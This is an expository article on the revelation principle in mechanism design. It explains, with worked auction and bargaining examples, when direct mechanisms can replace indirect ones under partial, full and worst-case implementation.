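# The revelation principle and worst-case implementation: when direct mechanisms can stand in for mechanisms that only restrict the set of equilibria

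## Mechanisms, equilibria and what it means to implement an outcome

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to design rules for interactions among self-interested participants with private information. In the standard example, a seller owns one object, worth nothing to her, and two buyers want it. Each buyer knows his own value for the object. The seller knows only that the two values are independent and that each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If she knew both values, she could charge the buyer with the higher value a price just below it. Because she doesn't, she has to choose rules for the sale, which could be sealed bids, an open auction, a fixed price, several rounds of haggling, or a new procedure.

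There are infinitely many possible rules, so economists rely on a shortcut called the revelation principle. For any rules and any equilibrium of the buyers' behavior under them, the seller can get the same result from rules under which each buyer states his value and does best by stating it honestly. But the shortcut reproduces only one equilibrium, and rules often have several. In *Optimal Auction Design*, the classic treatment of the seller's problem, Myerson (1981) looked for an auction that "has a Nash equilibrium giving [the seller] the highest possible expected utility". One good equilibrium is enough for that aim, but a seller who fears that the buyers will settle on a worse one cannot assume that the shortcut still works. When can a designer whose rules only restrict the set of equilibria, without selecting one, still limit her search to rules under which people report what they know?

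### The parts of a mechanism

The principal writes the rules, and the agents act within them. An agent's type is his private information, here his value for the object. The types are drawn from a probability distribution called the prior, which everyone knows.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the idea of a mechanism to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 Hurwicz described it as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. A mechanism therefore consists of a set of messages for each agent and an outcome rule. An agent's strategy is a plan for which message to send for each type he might have, and it may involve randomizing.

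The notation follows Whitmeyer (2026), *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*. $\Delta(X)$ is the set of probability distributions over $X$, so an outcome rule may prescribe a lottery.

| Term | Symbol | In the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Type of agent $i$ | $t_i \in T_i$ | his value for the object |
| Prior | $p$, over type profiles $t=(t_1,\dots,t_n)$ | two independent, uniform values |
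| Outcome | $x \in X$ | who gets the object and who pays what |
| Agent's payoff | $u_i(x,t)$ | value minus price if he wins, otherwise 0 |
| Principal's payoff | $v(x,t)$ | revenue |
| Message | $a_i \in A_i$ | a bid |
| Outcome rule | $g: A \to \Delta(X)$ | "the highest bidder wins and pays his bid" |
| Strategy | $\sigma_i: T_i \to \Delta(A_i)$ | "bid half my value" |

Whitmeyer assumes that all these sets are finite and that every type profile has positive probability. The sale has a continuum of values, so sums become integrals, but the definitions stay the same.

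A mechanism is direct if the only messages are reports of one's own type, that is, if $A_i = T_i$ for every agent. A direct mechanism is therefore a function $D: T \to \Delta(X)$ from reported types to outcomes. Agents can misreport their types. If honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, the direct mechanism is incentive-compatible (Whitmeyer's word is "truthful").

### Two kinds of equilibrium

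In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each agent's message is best for him whatever the others send. Suppose that an agent's payoff depends on the outcome and on his own type only, a case known as private values. The strategy $a_i^*$ is dominant if, for every type $t_i$, every alternative message $a_i'$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the other agents' messages,

$$u_i\big(g(a_i^*(t_i),a_{-i}),t_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(g(a_i',a_{-i}),t_i\big).$$

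A Bayesian Nash equilibrium asks for less. Each agent's message has to be best only on average, given his beliefs about the others' types and given the strategies the others in fact follow. An agent of type $t_i$ who sends $a_i$ in mechanism $M$ expects

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,u_i\big(g(a_i,a_{-i}),\,t\big)\;\Big|\;t_i\Big], \qquad \text{each other agent } j \text{ drawing } a_j \text{ from } \sigma_j(t_j),$$

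an average over the types the others may have, weighted by the prior $p$ once he has taken his own type into account, and then over the messages those types send. The strategies $\sigma = (\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n)$ form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if every message that any type sends with positive probability maximizes this expression for that type. $\mathsf{Eq}(M)$ denotes the set of all such equilibria.

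*Introduction to Mechanism Design* (Shi, 2014) compares two auctions for exactly this sale that show the difference. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays his own bid. Suppose buyer 2 always bids half his value. If buyer 1 bids $b \le 1/2$, he wins with probability $2b$ and earns $(t_1-b)\cdot 2b$ on average, which is largest at $b=t_1/2$. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same, so the two strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, but they are not dominant. A buyer with value 0.8 bids 0.4 in this equilibrium, but he would do better to bid just over 0.1 against a rival who always bids 0.1.

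In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so a buyer's own bid determines whether he wins but not what he pays. If the rival bids 0.6, the buyer with value 0.8 earns 0.2 with any bid above 0.6 and nothing with any lower bid. If the rival bids 0.9, he would lose 0.1 by winning. Bidding 0.8 is never worse than another bid, whatever the rival bids, so bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. The second-price auction is a direct mechanism, since a bid is a report of value, and it is incentive-compatible. First-price bids could also be read as reports of value, but honesty would not be an equilibrium, because a buyer who bids his value and wins gains nothing.

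In the equilibria just described, both auctions give the object to the buyer who values it more, and both earn the seller 1/3 on average. The higher value averages 2/3, and the seller collects half of it in the first-price auction. In the second-price auction she collects the lower value, which averages 1/3.

Every dominant-strategy equilibrium is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and it is a more robust prediction because a buyer needs no beliefs about his rival to find his best bid. But designers often can't rely on dominant strategies. Serrano (2003) explains in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* that when there are at least three alternatives and the designer can rule out no preferences, the only rules that can be implemented in dominant strategies are dictatorial, meaning that one agent always gets his favorite alternative. Much of the theory therefore uses Bayesian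 Nash equilibrium, which is what "equilibrium" means when unqualified.

### Some equilibrium, every equilibrium, the worst equilibrium

The second-price auction has Bayesian Nash equilibria besides the honest one. In one of them, buyer 1 always bids 1 and buyer 2 always bids 0. Buyer 1 always wins and pays nothing, so he cannot do better. Buyer 2 could win only by bidding at least 1, and he would then pay 1, which is at least as much as the object is worth to him. In this equilibrium, the object goes to the buyer with the lower value half the time, and the seller's revenue is zero.

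Whether this matters depends on what the seller set out to do. Write $f: T \to \Delta(X)$ for the outcome she wants at each type profile. A mechanism $M$ partially implements $f$ if some equilibrium in $\mathsf{Eq}(M)$ produces $f(t)$ at every $t$. It fully implements $f$ if it has an equilibrium and every equilibrium produces $f(t)$ at every $t$. The second-price auction partially implements "the buyer with the higher value gets the object" and does not fully implement it. (If one counts only dominant-strategy equilibria, the bad outcome disappears, so full implementation is always relative to an equilibrium concept.)

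The term "weak implementation" has more than one meaning in the literature. Shi uses it to mean partial implementation. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, use it for mechanisms in which every equilibrium outcome is acceptable but some acceptable outcomes may not arise in any equilibrium. When the target specifies a single outcome at each type profile, as $f$ does, weak implementation in their sense is the same as full implementation.

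One can object that buyer 2 has no good reason to bid 0, since bidding his value would never hurt him and would help him if buyer 1 made a mistake. Some theorists discard equilibria that contain strategies like bidding 0, which would rule out this one. But Maskin and Sjostrom warn that a planner cannot choose whichever equilibrium concept suits her purposes, because the concept has to fit how people will really play. Low-price equilibria also matter in practice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Robert Wilson's work on auctions of divisible goods, in which bidders can tacitly share out the goods at a very low price. It also cites Paul Klemperer's judgment that this kind of implicit collusion has plagued real auctions, including the British electricity market.

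A seller who takes the danger seriously need not insist on full implementation. She may care only about her payoff and want its lowest equilibrium value to be as high as possible. Let $\Pi(M,\sigma)$ be her expected payoff in equilibrium $\sigma$, and let

$$S(M) = \{\Pi(M,\sigma) : \sigma \in \mathsf{Eq}(M)\}$$

be the set of payoffs she might face. The guarantee of $M$ is the lowest payoff in $S(M)$. For the second-price auction it is zero.

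With a reserve price $r$, the seller keeps the object if no bid reaches $r$. In the bad equilibrium, buyer 1 now bids 1 whenever his value is at least $r$, buyer 2 bids exactly $r$ whenever his value is at least $r$, and each stays out otherwise. The seller gets $r$ whenever at least one value reaches $r$, so expected revenue is $r(1-r^2)$.

No equilibrium brings in less revenue. A buyer whose value is below $r$ does not bid $r$ or more, because such a bid avoids a loss only if the rival always beats it, and then the rival would sometimes win at a loss. A buyer whose value is above $r$ therefore has a positive chance of being the only bidder and buying at $r$ for a profit, so he bids. The object thus sells whenever some value exceeds $r$, and never for less than $r$.

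| Reserve price | Revenue if both buyers are honest | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| 0.577 | 0.410 | 0.385 |

A seller who counts on honest bids sets the reserve at 1/2 and expects revenue of 5/12, the figure Shi gives. A seller who judges second-price auctions by the revenue they guarantee sets it at $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.577, and accepts slightly less revenue in the honest equilibrium in exchange for a higher guarantee. Her auction still has several equilibria with different revenues, so it does not fully implement any outcome she intended, but the guarantee does not require full implementation.

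In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) uses "worst-case implementation" to mean obtaining a payoff as a mechanism's guarantee, and describes it as a weaker requirement than full implementation. A mechanism that fully implements an outcome worth $v$ to the principal has a guarantee of $v$, but a mechanism with that guarantee may also have many other equilibria, provided that none is worse for her. Iakovlev studies a principal facing a single agent and counts only non-trivial equilibria, those in which the agent sends at least two different messages with positive probability.

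### What it means to commit

All of this assumes that the principal follows her own rule. In Shi's order of events, she announces a mechanism and commits to it, the agents decide whether to take part, and those who accept then play. Committing means that she binds herself, before any message arrives, to carry out $g(a)$ for every combination of messages $a$, even when she would then prefer to do something else.

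The reserve price shows why this matters. If the reserve is 1/2, both buyers' values are below it with probability 1/4, and the seller then keeps an object that is worthless to her even though a buyer might be willing to pay 0.4. She would like to reopen the sale at a lower price. If buyers expect her to do so, a buyer with a value of 0.6 has a reason to wait, and the reserve is no longer effective.

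Serrano finds a failure of commitment in the judgment of Solomon. Two women claim a baby, and the king asks both who the mother is. In Serrano's telling, his rule gives the baby to whichever woman both of them name and has it cut in half if they disagree. They disagree at first, but then the true mother, terrified, names the other woman. The rule now awards the baby to the impostor, but Solomon gives it to the true mother. Serrano calls this cheating and points out that if the impostor had foreseen it, she would probably have started crying as well. Maskin and Sjostrom raise the same difficulty for mechanisms that rely on harsh penalties after unexpected messages, since a planner who hears such a message may prefer to "tear up" the mechanism.

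Most of mechanism design sets this worry aside by assuming full commitment. Iakovlev instead lets the principal choose how much to commit. In his model, the agent's type is the state of the world, $\theta$, which only the agent observes. The principal first chooses a pair $Q = (\pi,\chi)$. The committed plan $\pi$ assigns an action, possibly random, to each message, and the commitment probability $\chi$ is the chance that the plan binds her. The agent then sends a message $m$, and the principal acts. With probability $1-\chi$ the plan does not bind her, and she takes the action that seems best given what she infers from the message. Full commitment is $\chi=1$, and partial commitment is any $\chi$ strictly between 0 and 1. Iakovlev mainly interprets the model as automation, where a fixed algorithm decides a share $\chi$ of cases, such as loan applications, and people with discretion decide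 the rest.

Under full commitment, the agent can work out his best message from the plan alone. Under partial commitment, he must also consider what an uncommitted principal would infer from each message, which depends on how he reports in each state. An equilibrium of $Q$ therefore consists of the agent's reporting strategy $\sigma_A$ and the uncommitted principal's response $\sigma_P$, each a best reply to the other. The principal can change which reporting strategies are possible in equilibrium by changing $\chi$ as well as $\pi$.

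## The standard revelation principle and its proof

A principal who commits fully can replace any mechanism with one in which she asks the agents for their types. Suppose she has a mechanism $M$ and expects the agents to play an equilibrium $\sigma$ of it. She then knows which message each type of each agent would send, so she can collect reports of types, send the corresponding messages herself, and carry out the outcome $M$ prescribes. An agent who was willing to send a message himself has no reason to misreport his type when the principal will send that message for him.

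If the agents report $r=(r_1,\dots,r_n)$, the new mechanism gives the lottery

$$D(r)=\sum_{a\in A}\Big(\prod_i \sigma_i(a_i\mid r_i)\Big)\,g(a),$$

where $\sigma_i(a_i\mid r_i)$ is the probability with which type $r_i$ of agent $i$ sends message $a_i$. Whitmeyer writes the construction in this general form because agents may randomize. When every type sends a single message, it reduces to $D(r)=g(\sigma(r))$.

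The revelation principle is the theorem that honest reporting is an equilibrium of $D$ and leads to the same outcomes as $\sigma$ did in $M$. There is a version for each equilibrium concept:

- If $\sigma$ consists of dominant strategies in $M$, then honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every agent in $D$.
- If $\sigma$ is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of $M$, then honest reporting by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of $D$.

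### Where the principle came from

The dominant-strategy version grew out of voting theory. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that no significant voting system without an element of chance can prevent voters from gaining by misrepresenting their preferences. He derived this from a more general theorem about game forms, which are rules without payoffs, or mechanisms in the sense used here. If each voter has a dominant strategy $\sigma_i(P_i)$ for every preference ordering $P_i$, one can define a voting scheme directly on preferences. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, writes this step as $v(P)=g(\sigma(P))$, which is the construction above. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences counts Gibbard's result as the first version of the revelation principle.

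Several economists then independently extended the principle to Bayesian equilibrium. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) states and proves both versions, each in a few lines. Myerson had already circulated an early version of his 1979 article as *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (1977). The Academy also credits the extension to Bengt Holmström, to Robert Rosenthal, and to Milton Harris and Robert Townsend jointly.

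In 1982 Myerson extended the principle to agents who also take actions that nobody else can observe, such as working hard or slacking. The principal now collects reports in confidence and privately recommends an action to each agent. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, sketches the proof. The principal works out what each agent would have reported and done in the old equilibrium, and recommends that he do what he would have done there. If an agent could gain by deceiving or disobeying her, he could also have gained by departing from his own plan in the old equilibrium, but in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

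A similar idea appeared in Moscow at about the same time. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, pairs the revelation principle with the "fair play principle" that Vladimir Burkov formulated in 1969 for planners who depend on their subordinates' reports. The two schools did not cite each other in their early years.

### The proof for dominant strategies

Assume private values, and let $s_i(t_i)$ be a dominant message for type $t_i$ of agent $i$ in $M$. Suppose this agent considers reporting some other type $r_i$ in $D$, and let $r_{-i}$ be any reports by the other agents.

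The principal turns the others' reports into the messages $s_{-i}(r_{-i})$. If agent $i$ is honest, she sends $s_i(t_i)$ for him, and if he lies, she sends $s_i(r_i)$. Both are messages he could have sent in $M$. Since $s_i(t_i)$ is dominant, it is at least as good for him as $s_i(r_i)$ against the messages she sends for the others:

$$u_i\big(g(s_i(t_i),\,s_{-i}(r_{-i})),\,t_i\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(g(s_i(r_i),\,s_{-i}(r_{-i})),\,t_i\big).$$

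By the definition of $D$, the left side is his payoff in $D$ from honesty and the right side is his payoff from the lie. So

$$u_i\big(D(t_i,r_{-i}),t_i\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(D(r_i,r_{-i}),t_i\big)$$

for every $t_i$, $r_i$ and $r_{-i}$, which is what it means for honesty to be dominant. When everyone is honest, $D(t)=g(s(t))$, the outcome of the original equilibrium.

### The proof for Bayesian equilibrium

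Let $\sigma$ be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of $M$, possibly in mixed strategies. Write $U_i(a_i\mid t_i)$ for the expected utility of type $t_i$ in $M$ from sending message $a_i$ when the other agents follow $\sigma$, and $U_i^*(t_i)$ for the highest expected utility he can get from any message. In equilibrium, every message that this type sends with positive probability gives him $U_i^*(t_i)$.

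Suppose that the other agents report honestly in $D$. The principal then sends messages on their behalf with exactly the frequencies that agent $i$ faced in $M$. If he reports $r_i$, she draws his message from $\sigma_i(r_i)$, and he expects

$$\sum_{a_i}\sigma_i(a_i\mid r_i)\,U_i(a_i\mid t_i).$$

This is an average of numbers that are each at most $U_i^*(t_i)$, so no report can give him more. If he reports his true type, every message the principal might draw gives him exactly $U_i^*(t_i)$, and so does the average. Reporting truthfully is therefore a best reply when the other agents do the same. At every type profile, the principal draws messages with the same probabilities as the agents did in the original equilibrium, so the distribution of outcomes is unchanged.

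With dominant strategies, the inequality holds for every list of reports the other agents might make, and the proof does not use the prior. The Bayesian proof requires the others to report honestly, because otherwise the principal would send messages for them with the wrong frequencies. It also uses the prior, which determines both the averages in $U_i$ and the equilibrium $\sigma$ from which the principal builds $D$, so she has to know the prior to write down the rule.

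Dasgupta and colleagues connected the two versions by proving that if honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium of a direct mechanism whatever the agents' beliefs, then honesty is a dominant strategy. If an agent could gain by lying when the other agents had some particular types, honesty would not be an equilibrium under beliefs that put all probability on those types.

### The first-price auction, rewritten

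In the first-price auction with two buyers whose values are uniform on $[0,1]$, each buyer bids half his value in equilibrium. In the direct version, the seller asks each buyer for his value, enters half of each report as that buyer's bid, and runs the auction. The buyer with the higher report wins and pays half of it.

A buyer with value $v$ who reports $r$ against an honest rival wins with probability $r$ and pays $r/2$, so he expects

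$$\Big(v-\frac r2\Big)r=\frac{v^2}{2}-\frac{(v-r)^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is largest at $r=v$, and a misreport in either direction lowers his expected payoff by $(v-r)^2/2$. For a buyer whose value is 0.8 and whose rival reports honestly, the table compares this rule with an auction in which the winner pays his whole report.

| Report | Chance of winning | Expected profit, winner pays his report | Expected profit, winner pays half his report |
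|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

When the winner pays his whole report, a buyer gains by understating his value. Under the rewritten rule, the seller lowers the report for him, so he would lose by understating his value himself, because he would win less often. The seller's average revenue is still 1/3.

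The factor of one half depends on the prior. Suppose the chance of a value below $x$ is $x^2$, so that high values are more common. If his rival is honest, a buyer with value 0.6 has an expected payoff of 0.108 from reporting honestly and 0.128 from reporting 0.8, so charging the winner half his report is no longer incentive-compatible. Under this prior, buyers in the ordinary first-price auction would bid two thirds of their values, and the matching direct mechanism charges the winner two thirds of his report.

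*Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025), a set of Brown University lecture notes, gives a dominant-strategy example that needs no such adjustment. The highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. A buyer wants to win exactly when twice the rival's bid is less than his value, so bidding half his value is dominant. If buyers instead report their values and the seller halves them, the winner pays the other buyer's full report, so the direct version is the ordinary second-price auction.

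### From a search over mechanisms to a list of inequalities

Without the principle, a principal looking for the best mechanism would have to consider every possible set of messages and every rule, and solve for the equilibria of each. With it, and as long as she may count on the equilibrium she prefers, she can look only at functions $D$ from types to lotteries. Her problem becomes

$$\max_{D}\;\sum_{t}p(t)\,v\big(D(t),t\big)$$

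subject to, for every agent $i$, true type $t_i$ and false report $r_i$,

$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\Big[u_i\big(D(t_i,t_{-i}),t\big)-u_i\big(D(r_i,t_{-i}),t\big)\Big]\;\ge\;0.$$

These inequalities are the incentive constraints. If agents are free to stay away, she adds participation constraints, which ensure that each type expects at least what he would get by staying away. With finitely many types and outcomes, the unknowns are the probabilities that $D$ assigns to each outcome, and both the objective and the constraints are linear in them, so she can solve the problem by linear programming.

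In an example from Myerson's lecture, a seller values an object at either \$0 or \$80, and a buyer values it at either \$100 or \$20. Each knows only his own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Trade would benefit both unless the seller's value is \$80 and the buyer's is \$20. Myerson calls the seller at \$0 and the buyer at \$100 "weak", because they would accept a wider range of prices, and he calls the other types "strong". A mediator wants to arrange as much of the beneficial trade as possible.

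One plan is to ask both traders for their values and set the price halfway between them whenever trade is worthwhile. This is not incentive-compatible, because a weak seller gains by claiming a value of \$80. If he is honest, he gets \$10 from a strong buyer and \$50 from a weak one, or \$30 on average. With the false claim he sells only to the weak buyer, but at \$90, and averages \$45.

To find a better one, Myerson considers plans that treat the two sides alike. Two weak traders always trade at \$50. A weak and a strong trader trade with probability $q$, at a price that leaves the weak one a profit of $y$. A strong buyer then pays $y$ for something worth \$20 to him, so participation requires $y\le 20$. A weak seller must not gain by posing as strong:

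$$\tfrac12\,q\,y+\tfrac12\cdot 50\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,q\,(100-y),\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\le\frac{25}{50-y}.$$

The buyer's constraints mirror these. Setting $y=20$ gives the largest possible $q$, which is 5/6. A trade that would benefit both sides then fails to happen with probability 1/12. The traders must also report separately. If a weak seller knew that the buyer had reported being weak, he would claim to be strong, since a 5/6 chance of \$80 is worth more than a sure \$50.

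The principle lets us rule out all procedures at once, including those with several rounds of offers or a deadline. Suppose an equilibrium of some procedure brought about every beneficial trade, with no outside subsidy and no type worse off for taking part. Its direct version would have to satisfy the constraints. A strong seller would sell half the time, so he would need to receive at least \$40 on average to cover his loss of an \$80 object. A weak seller could imitate him and so must expect a profit of at least \$40 too, and the same reasoning applies to a weak buyer. Each trader is weak half the time, so together they would need an expected profit of at least \$40. But the gains from trade are \$100 when both are weak, \$20 when exactly one is, and zero otherwise. They average only \$35, so no such procedure exists.

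When a solution exists, the principal can look for a more familiar set of rules with an equilibrium that produces the same outcomes as the direct mechanism, which the Academy calls "translating back". *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014) gives an example with two housemates who are deciding whether to pay \$300 to have a room painted. Each one's value for the job is uniformly distributed between \$0 and \$300. Under the best direct mechanism that covers the bill, they paint when their values add up to more than \$375. Each pays \$150, and the one with the higher value gives the other a third of the difference between their values. Few people would think of proposing this, but the same outcomes arise in an equilibrium of a simple procedure in which each writes down a bid, they paint if the bids total more than \$300, and they split any excess equally.

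### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the principal can fully commit, that every type can send every message, that agents maximize expected utility, and that the principal can choose which equilibrium the agents play. Commitment matters because the principal may learn more from honest reports than from the messages in $M$, and an agent will withhold information if the principal can use it against him.

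The proof uses the assumption about messages when it turns an agent's lie in $D$ into a deviation in $M$. An agent who falsely reports $r_i$ is treated as if he had sent type $r_i$'s message, and the argument requires that he could have sent it himself, which is not always true. Suppose a firm wants to hire only graduates, and every applicant wants the job. The firm can do this by requiring a diploma, but if it hires anyone who claims to have graduated, all the applicants will claim it. No direct mechanism based on reports alone can reproduce the diploma requirement, because applicants without a degree can lie about having one but have no diploma to show.

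The Bayesian proof uses expected utility in the averaging step. Suppose a type is indifferent between two messages and randomizes between them. The direct mechanism merges the messages into one report, so the agent faces a mixture of the two lotteries. If he maximizes expected utility, the mixture is worth the average of the two, and he loses nothing. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (Phade and Anantharam, 2021) showed that he may lose something if he follows cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's model in which people evaluate gains and losses with distorted probabilities.

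Their example has two players, each of whom is "mildly favorable" with probability 1/2, "unfavorable" with probability 3/8 and "super favorable" with probability 1/8. There are three options. For a mildly favorable player, option $a$ gives an even chance of 13.616 or 0, option $b$ gives an even chance of 8.616 or 3.8, and option $c$ gives a sure 5.816. The designer wants $c$ if at least one player is super favorable, and an even chance of $a$ or $b$ otherwise, because super favorable players value $c$ very highly.

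An indirect mechanism achieves this by giving the mildly favorable type two messages, one that favors $a$ and one that favors $b$. In equilibrium he tosses a coin to choose between them. He values a lottery at

$$3.8\,w(p_{3.8})+2.016\,w(p_{5.816})+2.8\,w(p_{8.616})+5\,w(p_{13.616}),$$

where $p_z$ is the probability of getting at least $z$ and $w$ is his weighting function. With $w(p)=p$ this would be the ordinary expected value. Phade and Anantharam use a $w$ that exaggerates small chances of a gain and understates large ones.

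| What the mildly favorable player does | 13.616 | 8.616 | 5.816 | 3.8 | 0 | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the message favoring $a$ | 3/8 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/8 | 5.8243 |
| Sends the message favoring $b$ | 1/16 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/16 | 5.8243 |
| Reports honestly in the direct version | 7/32 | 7/32 | 1/8 | 7/32 | 7/32 | 5.6993 |
| Claims to be super favorable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.816 |

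In the indirect mechanism, both of his messages are slightly better for him than posing as super favorable. In the direct version, honesty gives him the even mixture of the two lotteries, which he likes less than either of them, so he does better by lying. The designer cannot fix this by changing the outcome when both players are mildly favorable, because honesty would still give him at most 5.7993.

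The player does better in the indirect mechanism because he knows how his own coin landed, not because he wants to hide his type. Phade and Anantharam therefore let the designer toss a coin for each player and show him the result in private before he reports. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium with the intended outcomes. These preliminary messages let them recover a form of the revelation principle for these agents.

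The proof begins with the principal choosing the equilibrium $\sigma$ from which she builds $D$. A mechanism with several equilibria has a direct version for each, as badger points out, and any of these direct versions may also have dishonest equilibria. Dasgupta and colleagues accordingly made their result conditional, saying that a planner "need never consider indirect mechanisms" if all she requires is a direct mechanism with an honest equilibrium that gives the right outcomes. They noted that economists had commonly assumed that agents will be honest whenever honesty is an equilibrium strategy. A principal who judges mechanisms by their guarantee cannot assume this.

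## Why a direct mechanism can have unwanted equilibria

Besides its honest equilibrium, which earns the seller 1/3, the second-price auction has one in which buyer 1 always bids 1, buyer 2 always bids 0 and the seller earns nothing. It also has many equilibria between these two. For any number $c$ between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which each buyer bids honestly when his own value is above $c$. When their values are below $c$, buyer 1 bids $c$ and buyer 2 bids 0. Buyer 2 could win only at a loss when his value is below $c$, and buyer 1 gets the object for nothing whenever buyer 2 bids 0. The seller's average revenue is $(1-c^3)/3$, so every revenue from 0 to 1/3 arises in some equilibrium. *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*, by Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, describes equilibria of this form for sales of several identical units to three or more buyers.

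With at least three buyers and a single object, a small reserve price eliminates the unwanted equilibria. *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (2004) proves that any reserve that shuts out some values leaves only one equilibrium. Suppose the others hold back so that buyer 1 can win at a low price. When buyer 1's value is below the reserve, he stays out and the others compete among themselves, which gives each of them a reason to bid his value. This argument fails with only two buyers, because buyer 2 has no rival when buyer 1 stays out and can bid just the reserve. A seller facing three buyers with uniform values can therefore raise her guarantee from 0 to about 1/2 with a reserve close to zero.

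A direct mechanism can be free of bad equilibria, but incentive compatibility does not ensure this. *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* (Palfrey and Srivastava 1989) points out that incentive compatibility only requires honesty to be at least as good for an agent as lying when all the other agents are honest. It does not limit what an agent gains from lying when the others lie too.

### The messages that a direct mechanism leaves out

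When the principal builds a direct mechanism from an equilibrium $\sigma$ of $M$, she keeps only the messages that some type sends in $\sigma$. Dropping the other messages can remove equilibria of $M$ that use them. It can also create equilibria. Some combinations of strategies fail to be equilibria of $M$ only because an agent would rather send a message that nobody sends in $\sigma$, and they become equilibria once that message is removed.

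Palfrey and Srivastava give an example with two agents and two ways of dividing some goods, $x$ and $y$. Agent 1 is equally likely to be "choosy", in which case he prefers $x$, or "easygoing", in which case he is indifferent between them. (The labels are added here.) Agent 2 has only one type and prefers $y$. The designer wants $x$ if agent 1 is choosy and $y$ if he is easygoing.

In the direct mechanism, agent 1 reports his type and agent 2 has nothing to report. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is always reporting "choosy", since the easygoing type loses nothing by lying. Agent 2 then always gets $x$. Discarding implausible equilibria doesn't help, because the usual ways of doing so depend on how agent 1 would act if agent 2 might make a mistake, and agent 2 can't make a mistake with only one message.

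Palfrey and Srivastava therefore give agent 2 an extra message, $N$, which swaps the outcomes.

| Agent 1's report | Agent 2 reports his type | Agent 2 sends $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| "choosy" | $x$ | $y$ |
| "easygoing" | $y$ | $x$ |

If agent 1 always says "choosy", agent 2 now sends $N$ and gets $y$ every time. The choosy type would then rather say "easygoing", which eliminates the bad equilibrium. Two equilibria in pure strategies (strategies without randomizing) remain. In one, agent 1 is honest and agent 2 reports his type. In the other, both types of agent 1 lie and agent 2 sends $N$. Both give the intended outcomes. No direct mechanism can do this, because agent 2 would have only one message.

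Palfrey and Srivastava consider only pure strategies, and the example depends on that restriction. Suppose agent 2 tosses a fair coin to choose his message. Agent 1 then faces an even chance of $x$ and $y$ whatever he reports, so honesty is a best response. If agent 1 is honest, agent 2 is indifferent between his two messages, so tossing the coin is also a best response. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium, and it gives the wrong outcome half the time.

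### Unused messages and dominant strategies

Unused messages can matter even when every agent has a dominant strategy. Repullo (1985), in *Implementation in Dominant Strategies under Complete and Incomplete Information*, constructs a mechanism with four outcomes and three messages for each agent.

| | Agent 2 sends 1 | Agent 2 sends 2 | Agent 2 sends 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sends 1 | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ |
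| Agent 1 sends 2 | $c$ | $d$ | $c$ |
| Agent 1 sends 3 | $c$ | $b$ | $a$ |

Each agent has two types, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Message 1 is dominant for $\theta$, message 2 is dominant for $\theta'$, and message 3 is dominant for neither type. The designer wants the outcomes that these dominant strategies produce, so the desired outcome is $a$ when both agents are of type $\theta$.

Type $\theta$ of agent 1 gets 2 from $a$ or $c$ and 4 from $b$ or $d$. If agent 2 sends message 1, 2 or 3, message 1 therefore gives him 2, 4 or 4 respectively, and message 2 gives him 2, 4 or 2. Message 1 is better only if agent 2 sends message 3. The direct version has no third message, so both reports become dominant for him, and the same is true of type $\theta$ of agent 2. If both are of type $\theta$ and both claim to be $\theta'$, the outcome is $d$ instead of $a$. Each then gets 4 instead of 2, so both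 gain by coordinating on the lie.

Message 3 rules out this outcome only if we count just dominant strategies. Repullo's original mechanism also has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which everyone always sends message 2 and the outcome is always $d$. He proves more generally that if $\sigma$ consists of dominant strategies in $M$, then every Bayesian equilibrium outcome of the direct version is also an equilibrium outcome of $M$. In an equilibrium of the direct version, each agent's report does at least as well for him as an honest one. If he reported honestly, the principal would send the agent's dominant message, which does at least as well as any other message in $M$. The agent therefore has no reason to deviate in $M$ from the message that his equilibrium report produces.

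So a seller cannot avoid the second-price auction's bad equilibria by switching to other rules with the same outcomes in dominant strategies, because any such rules also have an equilibrium with zero revenue. A direct version can add Bayesian equilibrium outcomes only when the original mechanism's equilibrium strategies are not dominant, as in Palfrey and Srivastava's example.

### Type reports plus extra messages

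Direct mechanisms are not enough for full implementation, but a designer does not have to search through every possible mechanism. In 1990 Dilip Mookherjee and Stefan Reichelstein proved that if any mechanism fully implements $f$, then so does one in which each agent either reports a type or sends some other message, and in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. They called this result the augmented revelation principle.

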